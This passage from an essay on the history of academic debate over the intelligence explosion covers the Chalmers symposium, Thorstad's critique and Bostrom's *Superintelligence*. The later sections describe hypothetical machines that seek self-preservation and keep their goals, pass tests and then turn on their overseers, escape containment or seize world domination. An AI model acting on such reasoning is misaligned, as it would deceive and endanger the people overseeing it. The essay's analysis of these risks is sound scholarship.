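| Think it likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean towards it, or discuss it with sympathy | 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Steinhart, Shulman and Bostrom, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

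He left one article unclassified, by the philosopher Richard Brown, and his labels are rough. He classed Hanson as a mild sceptic, although Hanson agreed that superintelligence was coming. Hanson denied that anyone needed Chalmers's argument to see it.

Before the first issue came out, a reader of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, predicted that most of the replies would be negative or would try to play the idea down. Chalmers classified 25 of the articles and counted 15 as favourable. But only about twelve dealt mainly with whether there would be a singularity or human-level AI at all, and sceptics wrote eight of those, so the prediction was roughly right for that group. Most of the other articles were about what would follow from a singularity, or about consciousness and personal identity.

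Neither count is good evidence of what academics in general thought, because the editor had invited many of the contributors. The LessWrong announcement also listed the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland as having agreed to write, but neither appears in the final list. A reply from Block would have been especially useful, since Chalmers had tried in the article to answer Block's doubts about machine minds.

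### Doubts about human-level AI

Chalmers had set out his argument in numbered premises so that sceptics would have to choose which one to reject. By his own account, this only partly worked. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with the argument in detail, and the other four barely did. The three mild sceptics engaged with it at least a little.

Much of the criticism targeted the first premise, that human-level AI will exist within centuries. In *The singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers* (2012), the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that copying a brain would be extremely hard because neurons adapt to new situations and are not fixed components. Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, held that a brain cannot be separated from its body and surroundings. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought AI would lack culture.

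Chalmers replied to all three in much the same way, arguing that engineers can add whatever is missing. A model of a neuron can include the chemistry that changes it, and a machine can have a body and operate among other intelligent systems. He also did not need to equate intelligence with information processing. The steps of his argument still follow if readers replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout.

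This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but it fits less well with Chalmers's suggestion, elsewhere in the 2010 article, of keeping early machines inside a simulated world. Awret reports that Heylighen expected this confinement to make a machine much less capable. Chalmers could reply that simulated surroundings would be rich enough, but he conceded that simulating them would take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

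Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, argued that the brain might be too complex to emulate, and evolution too complex to repeat. Chalmers replied with a rough timetable. By 2100, he thought, people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how these change. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain's structure matters to intelligence, and a further century for the body and its environment. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". The timetable is so long that a critic who doubted only that emulation would arrive within decades could accept the whole reply.

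The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to refute the argument with the theory of computation. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also held that human minds already exceed ordinary computers, which would put even human-level AI out of reach. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all fall within the range of ordinary computation, and if they do, there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. If human brains do use some process beyond ordinary computation, that process exists in nature, and engineers might be able to use it too. The reply succeeds because Bringsjord used "intelligence" to mean a mathematical category that has little to do with how clever someone is.

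Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, thought that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could build anything more intelligent. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain, or let a machine learn, without such knowledge. Machine learning has largely supported his answer, since engineers train large neural networks without understanding in detail how the trained networks work.

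### Whether evolution shows that AI is feasible

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), who were on Chalmers's side, raised the hardest questions about his first premise. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, they pointed out a selection effect in his argument from evolution, like the one Tegmark and Bostrom had found in reassurances about particle colliders. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had appeared.

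Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom worked through the two leading approaches. In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but only 1 per cent are if it fell tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely.
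- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then cancels the advantage, and the odds are even.

The second approach overwhelmingly supports Chalmers. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers, so someone who began with even odds should now consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom recognized that many readers would object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The approach also implies that anyone who initially gives any chance to the existence of infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

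Someone who uses only the self-sampling assumption has to examine the evolutionary record. Human ancestors had to develop whatever intelligence requires, or nobody would be here to ask, but nothing guarantees that other lineages did too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Evolving fairly complex brains from simple nervous systems therefore seems not to require extraordinary luck. This evidence does not cover the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, or the later evolution of human-level ability, which no other species has reached.

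The timing of human evolution gives further evidence. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet completes n hard steps in time, the chance that it finishes them within the first fraction f of its habitable period is fⁿ. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which has roughly a billion years left. With seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of successful planets (0.8⁷) would finish so early, and with a hundred, hardly any would. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

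Shulman and Bostrom were much less encouraging about rerunning evolution on a computer. Their calculation goes as follows.

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. At a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them, and other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵.
2. Compressing a billion years of evolution into one year means running these neurons a billion times faster than life.
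3. Depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second.
4. The best supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful.

The lower figure looks about a thousand times too small. Even at one operation a second for each neuron, the simplest model Shulman and Bostrom mentioned, the first two steps give 10³⁴. A century of progress at the stated rate would add about 15 zeros and reach 10³¹, so the correction supports their conclusion that a century would not be enough. Much of evolution went into things like resistance to parasites, which engineers could skip, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether skipping them would remove 5, 10 or 25 zeros from the total.

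In "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom thought that the selection effect weakened the evolutionary argument but did not defeat it. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, but from then on he relied mainly on brain emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. This was a clearer concession than he made to any of his outright opponents.

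### Doubts about machines beyond the human level

Of the sceptics, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, came closest to the weak point of Chalmers's argument. He objected that if each generation of machines improves on its predecessor by much less than the one before did, their intelligence approaches a limit. He also denied that programmers can indefinitely improve any method of making AI.

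Chalmers replied that he had ruled out shrinking gains by defining the series so that each machine exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount, δ. He added that he needed extendible methods only to get a little past the human level, and that he expected the machines to find new methods after that. Both points are correct, but the definition doesn't show that machines would in fact keep improving by a fixed amount. McDermott's doubt therefore still applies to the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers himself considered the real issue.

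Chalmers then fell back on speed, imagining a system that does in one second what the hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would work about 160 million times as fast, and he judged it to be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Such a machine would certainly change the world, but by his own earlier distinction it would be faster rather than more intelligent.

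McDermott went on to argue in a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. McDermott required an extendible method to produce programs that quickly solve every problem in a very hard class, up to an ever larger size. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute answered that an intelligence explosion requires only programs that vastly outperform people, who cannot quickly solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser later wrote that McDermott had agreed with the rebuttal.

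An upper limit on intelligence could come from how intelligence is defined rather than from shrinking gains. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article but asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, had helped define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In his mathematical version of this definition, every agent has a score between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, although no real computer could run it.

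If there is a highest possible score, intelligence cannot grow without end. In a world of only noughts and crosses, any player could learn perfect play, and thinking faster would then add nothing. Perfect play exists in chess too, but finding it takes more computing than anyone can do, so programs can keep improving without reaching it.

Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion depends on the scale. If three successive machines score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, progress seems to be levelling off. If each score I is replaced by 1/(1 − I), the same machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, and progress looks explosive. Hutter found the first scale more natural, but he noted that a tiny lead might decide a contest between machines near the top of it. He doubted that humans were already close to the limit, though he could not rule it out.

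Chalmers did not address this point in his remarks on Hutter. Replying to McDermott, he wrote that it would be very surprising if evolution had nearly reached the limits of what is possible. That is a fair reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it does not indicate how quickly machines could do so.

Hutter also argued that an explosion might be hard to notice. If a simulated society and its surroundings speed up together, the people inside feel no change, though the outside world seems to slow down. People outside soon cannot follow what is happening. Chalmers thought that uneven changes would make an explosion noticeable, at least at first. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Hutter's commentary the best in the first issue apart from his own, but added that he had not learned much new.

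Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. However, Awret describes Aleksander as arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines, which directly contradicts the thesis. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander covers only the remoteness of AI and the need for self-knowledge.

The best test of the thesis came from a teacher in the audience at a talk Chalmers gave at Berkeley. A "superteacher" would be one who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that human brains have limits. A defender of Good's argument can say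 that designing machines is different, but then has to explain why a better designer's advantage carries over in full to the next design.

### Critics who left the premises alone

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought that humanity would probably be destroyed before it built a superintelligence. He borrowed Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people, we are probably in one. Our creators would then have good reason to switch us off before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like a job a scientist leaves running overnight, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them. Prinz also mentioned disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers did not need to deny these threats, because he had concluded only that superintelligence would arrive if no catastrophe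 intervened.

Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that human abilities have long been growing at an increasing rate, and that if the trend continues, civilisation will reach Chalmers's "superintelligence" within a few centuries anyway. By Hanson's figures, which Hutter quoted, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, and might double every month after another such jump.

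Chalmers replied that ordinary growth is too slow. Average scores on intelligence tests had been rising by three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ but far short of AI++. He added that Hanson gave no argument for an enormous speed-up. Hanson did give one, which was that growth had jumped before, but it is weak because two jumps in the whole of human history are not much to extrapolate from.

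Hanson also regarded conflict between people and machines as a case of the old conflict between generations, which societies already handle through savings, contracts and law. Chalmers objected that people might have nothing to offer that a far more capable machine wanted, and that the machine might have little reason to respect human law. Chalmers had much the stronger argument here, because both problems depend on what the machine values, so Hanson's solution requires somebody to have got those values roughly right already.

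### The weight of a critical reply

McDermott's critical replies are the symposium's best evidence of the subject's academic standing because of the effort he put into them. He was an established AI researcher who thought Chalmers's argument failed, but he still found it worth a technical report in addition to his commentary. He also corrected the commentary after the journal printed a faulty draft, and the LessWrong contents list *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* directed readers to his corrected version.

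Daniel Dennett was the most famous contributor, but his reply is much weaker evidence that the subject had gained academic standing. He was continuing a long quarrel with a colleague, and the reply reflects Chalmers's standing far more than the subject's. *The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) warmly praised the article and compared it to an Agatha Christie plot, but most of its ten pages are about Chalmers's view that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, including seven guesses at why he held it. According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection to the singularity argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

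Dennett and McDermott also thought people had better things to worry about. Dennett named society's dependence on the internet, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having perhaps a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a critic can still doubt that the hundred would achieve anything, and Chalmers admitted that they might not.

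Dennett remained unconvinced. In 2015 he compared the singularity to an urban legend in his answer to the Edge website's question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* But he continued to discuss it, and in 2019 he and Chalmers held a public debate, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*

Other philosophers came to the subject through problems they already worked on. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argued that people could not survive an upload that destroyed the brain, because a person would vanish from Australia and appear in the United States without passing through the places between. Chalmers replied that universities are objects too, and a university can move this way by decree. About six of the 26 articles dealt mainly with consciousness or personal identity. A philosopher can debate these topics while thinking an intelligence explosion absurd, so these articles are little evidence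 that the profession had accepted Good's argument as worth answering.

Chalmers also criticised his supporters. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, and Chalmers expected most physicists to reject several steps in his argument. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, argued that self-improving AI was already further along than philosophers knew. Chalmers noted that the working versions of Schmidhuber's designs lagged far behind the theory. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would stop anyone from building a more powerful one until people understood the risks. Chalmers pointed out that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary machine would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

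One LessWrong reader had expected the special issue to help junior academics who were already interested but felt they lacked permission to publish. That help may have mattered more than any single argument. A young philosopher could now cite a refereed journal debate between people a hiring committee would recognise.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a book with a similar design, came out at about the same time. It collected scientific and philosophical assessments for a Springer series, with short critical responses beside some of the chapters. One of its editors, the philosopher Eric Steinhart, had also contributed to the symposium.

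In one of the chapters, Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that machines better than people at science, manufacturing and strategy would not need to bargain with people, and might destroy what people value as a side effect. They wanted progress towards such machines to slow down until researchers knew how to give the machines stable and desirable goals.

Hanson's response, which *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces in full, is a sharper version of his reply to Chalmers. He rewrote a passage from the chapter with "descendants" in place of "machines", and argued that the worry was the old one about powerful children with different values. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. He called people who demand complete success, and would hold back progress until they can have it, "value totalitarians". He doubted their plan could work and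 feared the concentration of power it would need, since somebody would have to stop every other team in the world.

The person who reposted the response defended the chapter, arguing that calling a computer virus or a bomb design our "child" would be no reason to treat it like one. On this view, defenders of Hanson's analogy have to show that the machines would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. This seems right, and it rebuts the comparison to "brainwashing", Hanson's word for extreme attempts to fix children's values. But it doesn't address his point about power, because a worldwide ban on rival projects needs a strong enforcer whatever one calls the machines.

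Readers of that chapter thus found an objection in the same volume, something they would not have found in the Singularity Institute's own publications. But Hanson was not an outsider, since he had been arguing with Yudkowsky and Bostrom since the days of the Extropians' mailing list.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Ten years passed before a philosopher gave the growth assumptions the attention Chalmers had hoped for. David Thorstad circulated "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2022, and *Philosophical Studies* later published it. He gave five reasons to think that self-improving machines will not quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He noted the doubts of Nunn, Prinz and Plotnitsky about general intelligence but did not rely on them.

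1. A claim of such fast and long-lasting growth is extraordinary, so it needs unusually good evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the steady doubling in the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.
3. A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, so speeding up the other parts soon stops helping.
4. Machines need energy, materials and factories, and physical limits apply to all of these.
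5. Large increases in computing power have bought much smaller increases in performance. In chess, for example, computers have needed exponentially more power for roughly steady gains.

Thorstad also found that Chalmers and Bostrom had offered insufficient support for fast growth. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, for example, does not show that gains would continue through many generations of machines. McDermott had come close to raising this objection, but Chalmers avoided it by relying on a definition, and his 2012 reply does not adequately answer it.

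Thorstad's second reason is less damaging than it first appears. Suppose that every doubling of research effort doubles the quality of the machines r times, and that better machines do proportionately more research. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so, so r was roughly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but r was still above the level an explosion would require.

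Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the same test to AI software in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. The report was not a reply to Thorstad, but it bears directly on his argument. They concluded from limited evidence that r might well be above 1, in which case AI systems that took over software research could set off accelerating progress even without more chips. The estimates are uncertain, and they come from a period when researchers' supply of computing power was growing along with their numbers. If AI research depends on large experiments, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for computers, which is Thorstad's third reason.

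## Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. In 15 chapters, Bostrom set out the case for treating superintelligent machines as a danger, from how people might build one to how they might control it. Thorstad found some of the book's arguments for fast growth insufficient.

### A chapter that outgrew its book

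In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk that included one chapter on AI. Sandberg recalls that the chapter soon became unmanageable because the subject proved much deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. It grew into a research project of several years and then a separate book. The change suited the Institute, because its work on cognitive enhancement was ending and its staff had come to think that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe.

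Others discussed the argument for years before it was published. A study group at the Institute went through the work in progress, and its meetings led to papers on related problems. In January 2011, attendees at the Institute's Winter Intelligence Conference received an early manuscript. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new AI company, spoke at the conference. In September 2013, the Institute hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote.

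Two of the book's central claims also went through peer review before the book came out. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which became the subject of the book's seventh chapter. The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, an established journal on philosophy and AI, and Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees. Publication there was better evidence of acceptance than his 2002 paper on existential risk, which had appeared in a journal that transhumanists founded. But he did not argue in the 2012 paper that machines would improve quickly, so the referees did not assess the part of the book that critics have attacked most.

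### Paths to superintelligence

Bostrom examined five ways to reach superintelligence: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, better human brains (through drugs or genetic selection, for example), links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He thought machines would eventually surpass enhanced humans. Their owners can copy them, edit their programs, and add memory and processors, whereas a genetically improved child still takes years to grow up. Improving people might still matter, because cleverer people could build a superintelligent machine sooner or more safely.

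Bostrom was cautious about dates. In a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI, the median answers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Bostrom thought these answers gave too little probability to later arrival. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, reproduced the passage in which he said so. He observed that forecasters had been placing such machines about twenty years ahead since the 1940s. He suggested that twenty years is near enough to get attention and may also be about as long as the forecaster has left to work.

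### The speed of takeoff

Bostrom used "takeoff" for the period between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a slow takeoff, people could watch the machines improve and could correct mistakes, but in a fast one they would have to rely on what they had already prepared.

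To compare these cases, Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is "optimization power", the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. The equation is close to a definition, since it only separates effort from difficulty. The interesting claims are about how O and R change as I rises.

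1. Suppose that effort and difficulty are both constant, O = c and R = k. Then dI/dt = c/k, so I = I₀ + (c/k)t, where I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence grows in a straight line. A human team of fixed size might produce this kind of growth if its problem never got harder.
2. Suppose that the system does the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, O = αI, while difficulty stays at k. Then dI/dt = (α/k)I, so I = I₀e^(αt/k). Growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles every 0.69k/α units of time.
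3. Suppose that effort is still αI but difficulty rises in step with intelligence, R = ρI. The two I's cancel, which leaves dI/dt = α/ρ. Growth is linear again, even though the machine is working on itself with all its growing intelligence.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out a slightly more general form of the second and third cases, adding a constant amount of outside help, and got much the same results. In the following table, intelligence starts at 1 and grows at first by 0.1 a month. The figures are hypothetical, and the fourth column adds a case between the second and the third.

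| Months | Constant effort | Effort rises with intelligence | Difficulty also rises, as the square root of intelligence | Difficulty also rises, in step with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 11 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 7 | 403 | 16 | 7 |
| 120 | 13 | 162,755 | 49 | 13 |

After ten years, the machine's intelligence is either 13 or more than 160,000, depending only on how the difficulty of improving it changes. Chalmers covered the same gap with his proportionality thesis. If effort rises faster than intelligence, the equation can give infinite intelligence on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's examples that date is 18 months away, but he added that difficulty would rise before then, as the machine approached the physical limits of information processing.

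Bostrom therefore needed reasons to think that effort would rise and difficulty would not. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a summary for an online reading group, lists the ones he gave. A machine near the human level would attract interest and money. Later it would reach what he called the "crossover", the point after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does. On difficulty, researchers might be missing a single insight, and progress could be sudden once they had it. They could also buy more hardware, and the machine could quickly read everything on the internet. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

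Benthall was wrong to write that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expected it on several of his paths. Better diet and public health, for example, soon stop making people cleverer, and organisations around the world put enormous effort into improving themselves but become only a couple of per cent more productive each year. But Benthall was right that the argument requires recalcitrance not to rise much between the crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom gave little evidence for this.

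Grace was not convinced by the argument for a fairly fast takeoff either, and she used Google to show how far an organisation can be from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, its staff, who perhaps spend only 0.5 per cent of their working time searching the web, would save 0.05 per cent of their working time. The next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a difference to notice. A company would have to supply nearly everything its staff rely on before its products sped up its own work by much. Grace also doubted that a surge of interest would help as much as Bostrom supposed. Government funding for renewable energy research jumped around 1980, yet by several measures the field's rate of progress hardly changed. She presented this as only one example.

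Benthall tried to show that difficulty must rise in at least one important task, prediction. A machine can make better predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting more data. Its accuracy cannot go beyond perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot improve its starting assumptions intelligently without data, which it has to get from the world. Benthall concluded that a machine could not become superintelligent merely by rewriting its own program. That seems a fair objection to the idea that a program on a single computer could improve itself to superintelligence overnight. It is much weaker against Bostrom, who counted extra hardware among the main sources of rapid growth. The limits Benthall identified may also be far above human ability.

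### Decisive strategic advantage

If a fast takeoff took the leading project from human level to superintelligence in a few days, a competitor only six months behind would not catch up in time. The leader might then have what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

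Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it was not better than people at everything: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He also estimated how much there was to gain. According to the figures the reading group took from the book for *Superintelligence 8*, the matter and energy within reach of a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, or 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That allows 10²⁷ operations for each life, enough for about a century of thought at three times the processing speed he had estimated for the brain in 1998.

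*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a later attempt to restate the book as numbered premises, lists decisive advantage second, after the claim that superintelligence will probably arrive within decades or centuries. The premise deserves this place because if several groups had machines of similar ability, the others would oppose a badly designed one, and people might recover from its makers' first mistake. Bostrom also discussed that future, but his strongest warnings concern a single machine.

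Hanson thought it very unlikely that one project could pull far ahead of the whole world. He saw intelligence as a name for having many good mental tools, so "there's no one place to improve it". Bostrom argued that a single project could stay ahead if the takeoff took days, but that over decades its ideas would leak out, its staff would leave and its rivals would copy it. Anyone who doubts a fast takeoff therefore has good reason to doubt that one project would gain a decisive advantage.

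### Goals and the means to them

A dominant machine's actions would depend on its goals, and Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that people wrongly picture those goals as human. To show how alike human minds are compared with the minds that could exist, he imagined the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, and remarked that an observer might be unable to tell which was whose.

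Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of this skill can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very stupid system could not hold a complicated goal in its memory, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

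Chalmers had left open whether Kant was right that a fully rational being would be moral. Bostrom's definition allowed him to avoid the dispute. He borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom replied that it may be, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine could lack whatever part of reason reveals moral truth and still be very good at achieving its goals.

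This reply is strong, because a brilliant planner without moral insight is what Bostrom feared. But it makes the thesis a claim about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. To argue that such minds are a danger, Bostrom added that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. The philosophical argument does not support this engineering claim.

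Instrumental convergence makes the strange goals dangerous. Bostrom argued that some means are useful for almost any end, so people can predict roughly what a superintelligence would seek without knowing its final goal. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 had written of basic "drives" in AI systems. Bostrom disliked the word. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he pointed out, but nobody has a drive to do it. He named five convergent aims:

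- self-preservation, because a machine that still exists can go on working for its goal;
- keeping its present goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones;
- greater intelligence, because better decisions make success more likely;
- better technology, because it turns the same materials into more of whatever the machine values;
- more resources, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything.

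Each of these instrumental goals has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not want more intelligence if thinking uses a lot of resources and it has expert advice. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life. Bostrom also admitted that the argument becomes much less clear when the machine has rivals of similar power.

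Modest goals do not obviously solve the problem. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check its count, since each check would slightly reduce its doubt and might not interfere with any other goal. Davis, whose review appears below, mocked a version of this example. The example depends on the machine having no other goals and treating even a tiny doubt as worth any effort to reduce. A designer could tell the machine to stop when it is 99 per cent sure, but it would then have to estimate its own certainty honestly.

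### Giving a machine the right goals

Bostrom sorted precautions into two groups. "Capability control" limits what a machine can do, for example by sealing it off from the world or by installing tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger. "Motivation selection" means trying to give it goals acceptable to people. He thought capability control might fail against a machine much cleverer than the people containing it, and that they would need motivation selection as well.

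Bostrom argued that good behaviour in tests would not prove a machine safe. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. While people control its computers, it gets more digits by cooperating with them. If it later expects to get more digits by destroying the people, its behaviour will change at once, although its goal has stayed the same. The system in Yudkowsky's story of the tanks learned the wrong thing by accident, whereas Bostrom's machine may understand the test and have a reason to pass it.

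Choosing the goals is difficult. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Institute, suggested that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might seal them in concrete coffins and supply them with heroin. More careful wording might prevent that result but allow another. Bostrom thought that programmers would have to define terms such as "happiness", and that each definition "must bottom out in the AI's programming language", but nobody knew how to do this.

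Bostrom preferred an indirect approach, in which programmers could describe a process for finding the right values and have the machine carry it out, rather than write down the values themselves. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, in which the machine works out what better-informed people would decide. Programmers then need to know less about ethics, but they must still describe the process correctly and give the machine the goal of carrying it out.

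### The scholarly reviews

In June 2015, *Minds and Machines* published *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, a review by Paul Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf. Thorn accepted the main thesis, that AI may well be a significant risk to humanity's future, but objected to a small part of the book. A superintelligence with good goals could still do great harm if it was badly wrong about the world. Bostrom was fairly optimistic about this problem because of a result in probability theory. If two reasoners start with somewhat different beliefs and update them in the standard way on the same plentiful evidence, their beliefs converge. Thorn replied that the result takes the evidence for granted. Somebody has to tell the machine what counts as evidence, and philosophers have no agreed account of that.

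A defender of Bostrom could answer that a machine with hopeless standards of evidence would never become superintelligent, so engineers would have to solve most of this problem to make it work at all. This seems right for everyday matters, where the machine's failures would soon be evident, but it is less reassuring for questions that are never clearly tested, such as whether the machine is in a simulation. Thorn himself noted that his objection makes the safety problem harder than Bostrom had said.

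Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for *Futures*, the journal that had published Bostrom's paper on human-level machines in 2003. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) thought it by far the best work on the subject. He credited it with demolishing the "null hypothesis", Bostrom's name for the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. But he did not think Bostrom had settled how fast AI would progress. He cited Hanson and Grace, and also the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might one day stop progress. Bengio remarked that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

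Brundage's more original complaint was about policy. Bostrom recommended that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but he gave little help in telling them apart. He wanted AI projects to cooperate but didn't explain how to get competing companies to do so. The best defence is that the book came early. Nobody could have drafted sensible rules in 2014 for machines whose design was unknown, and a principle can be useful before anyone knows how to apply it. Still, a reader who finished the book convinced of the danger would have had very little idea what to ask a government to do.

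#### Ernest Davis on intelligence, power and ethics

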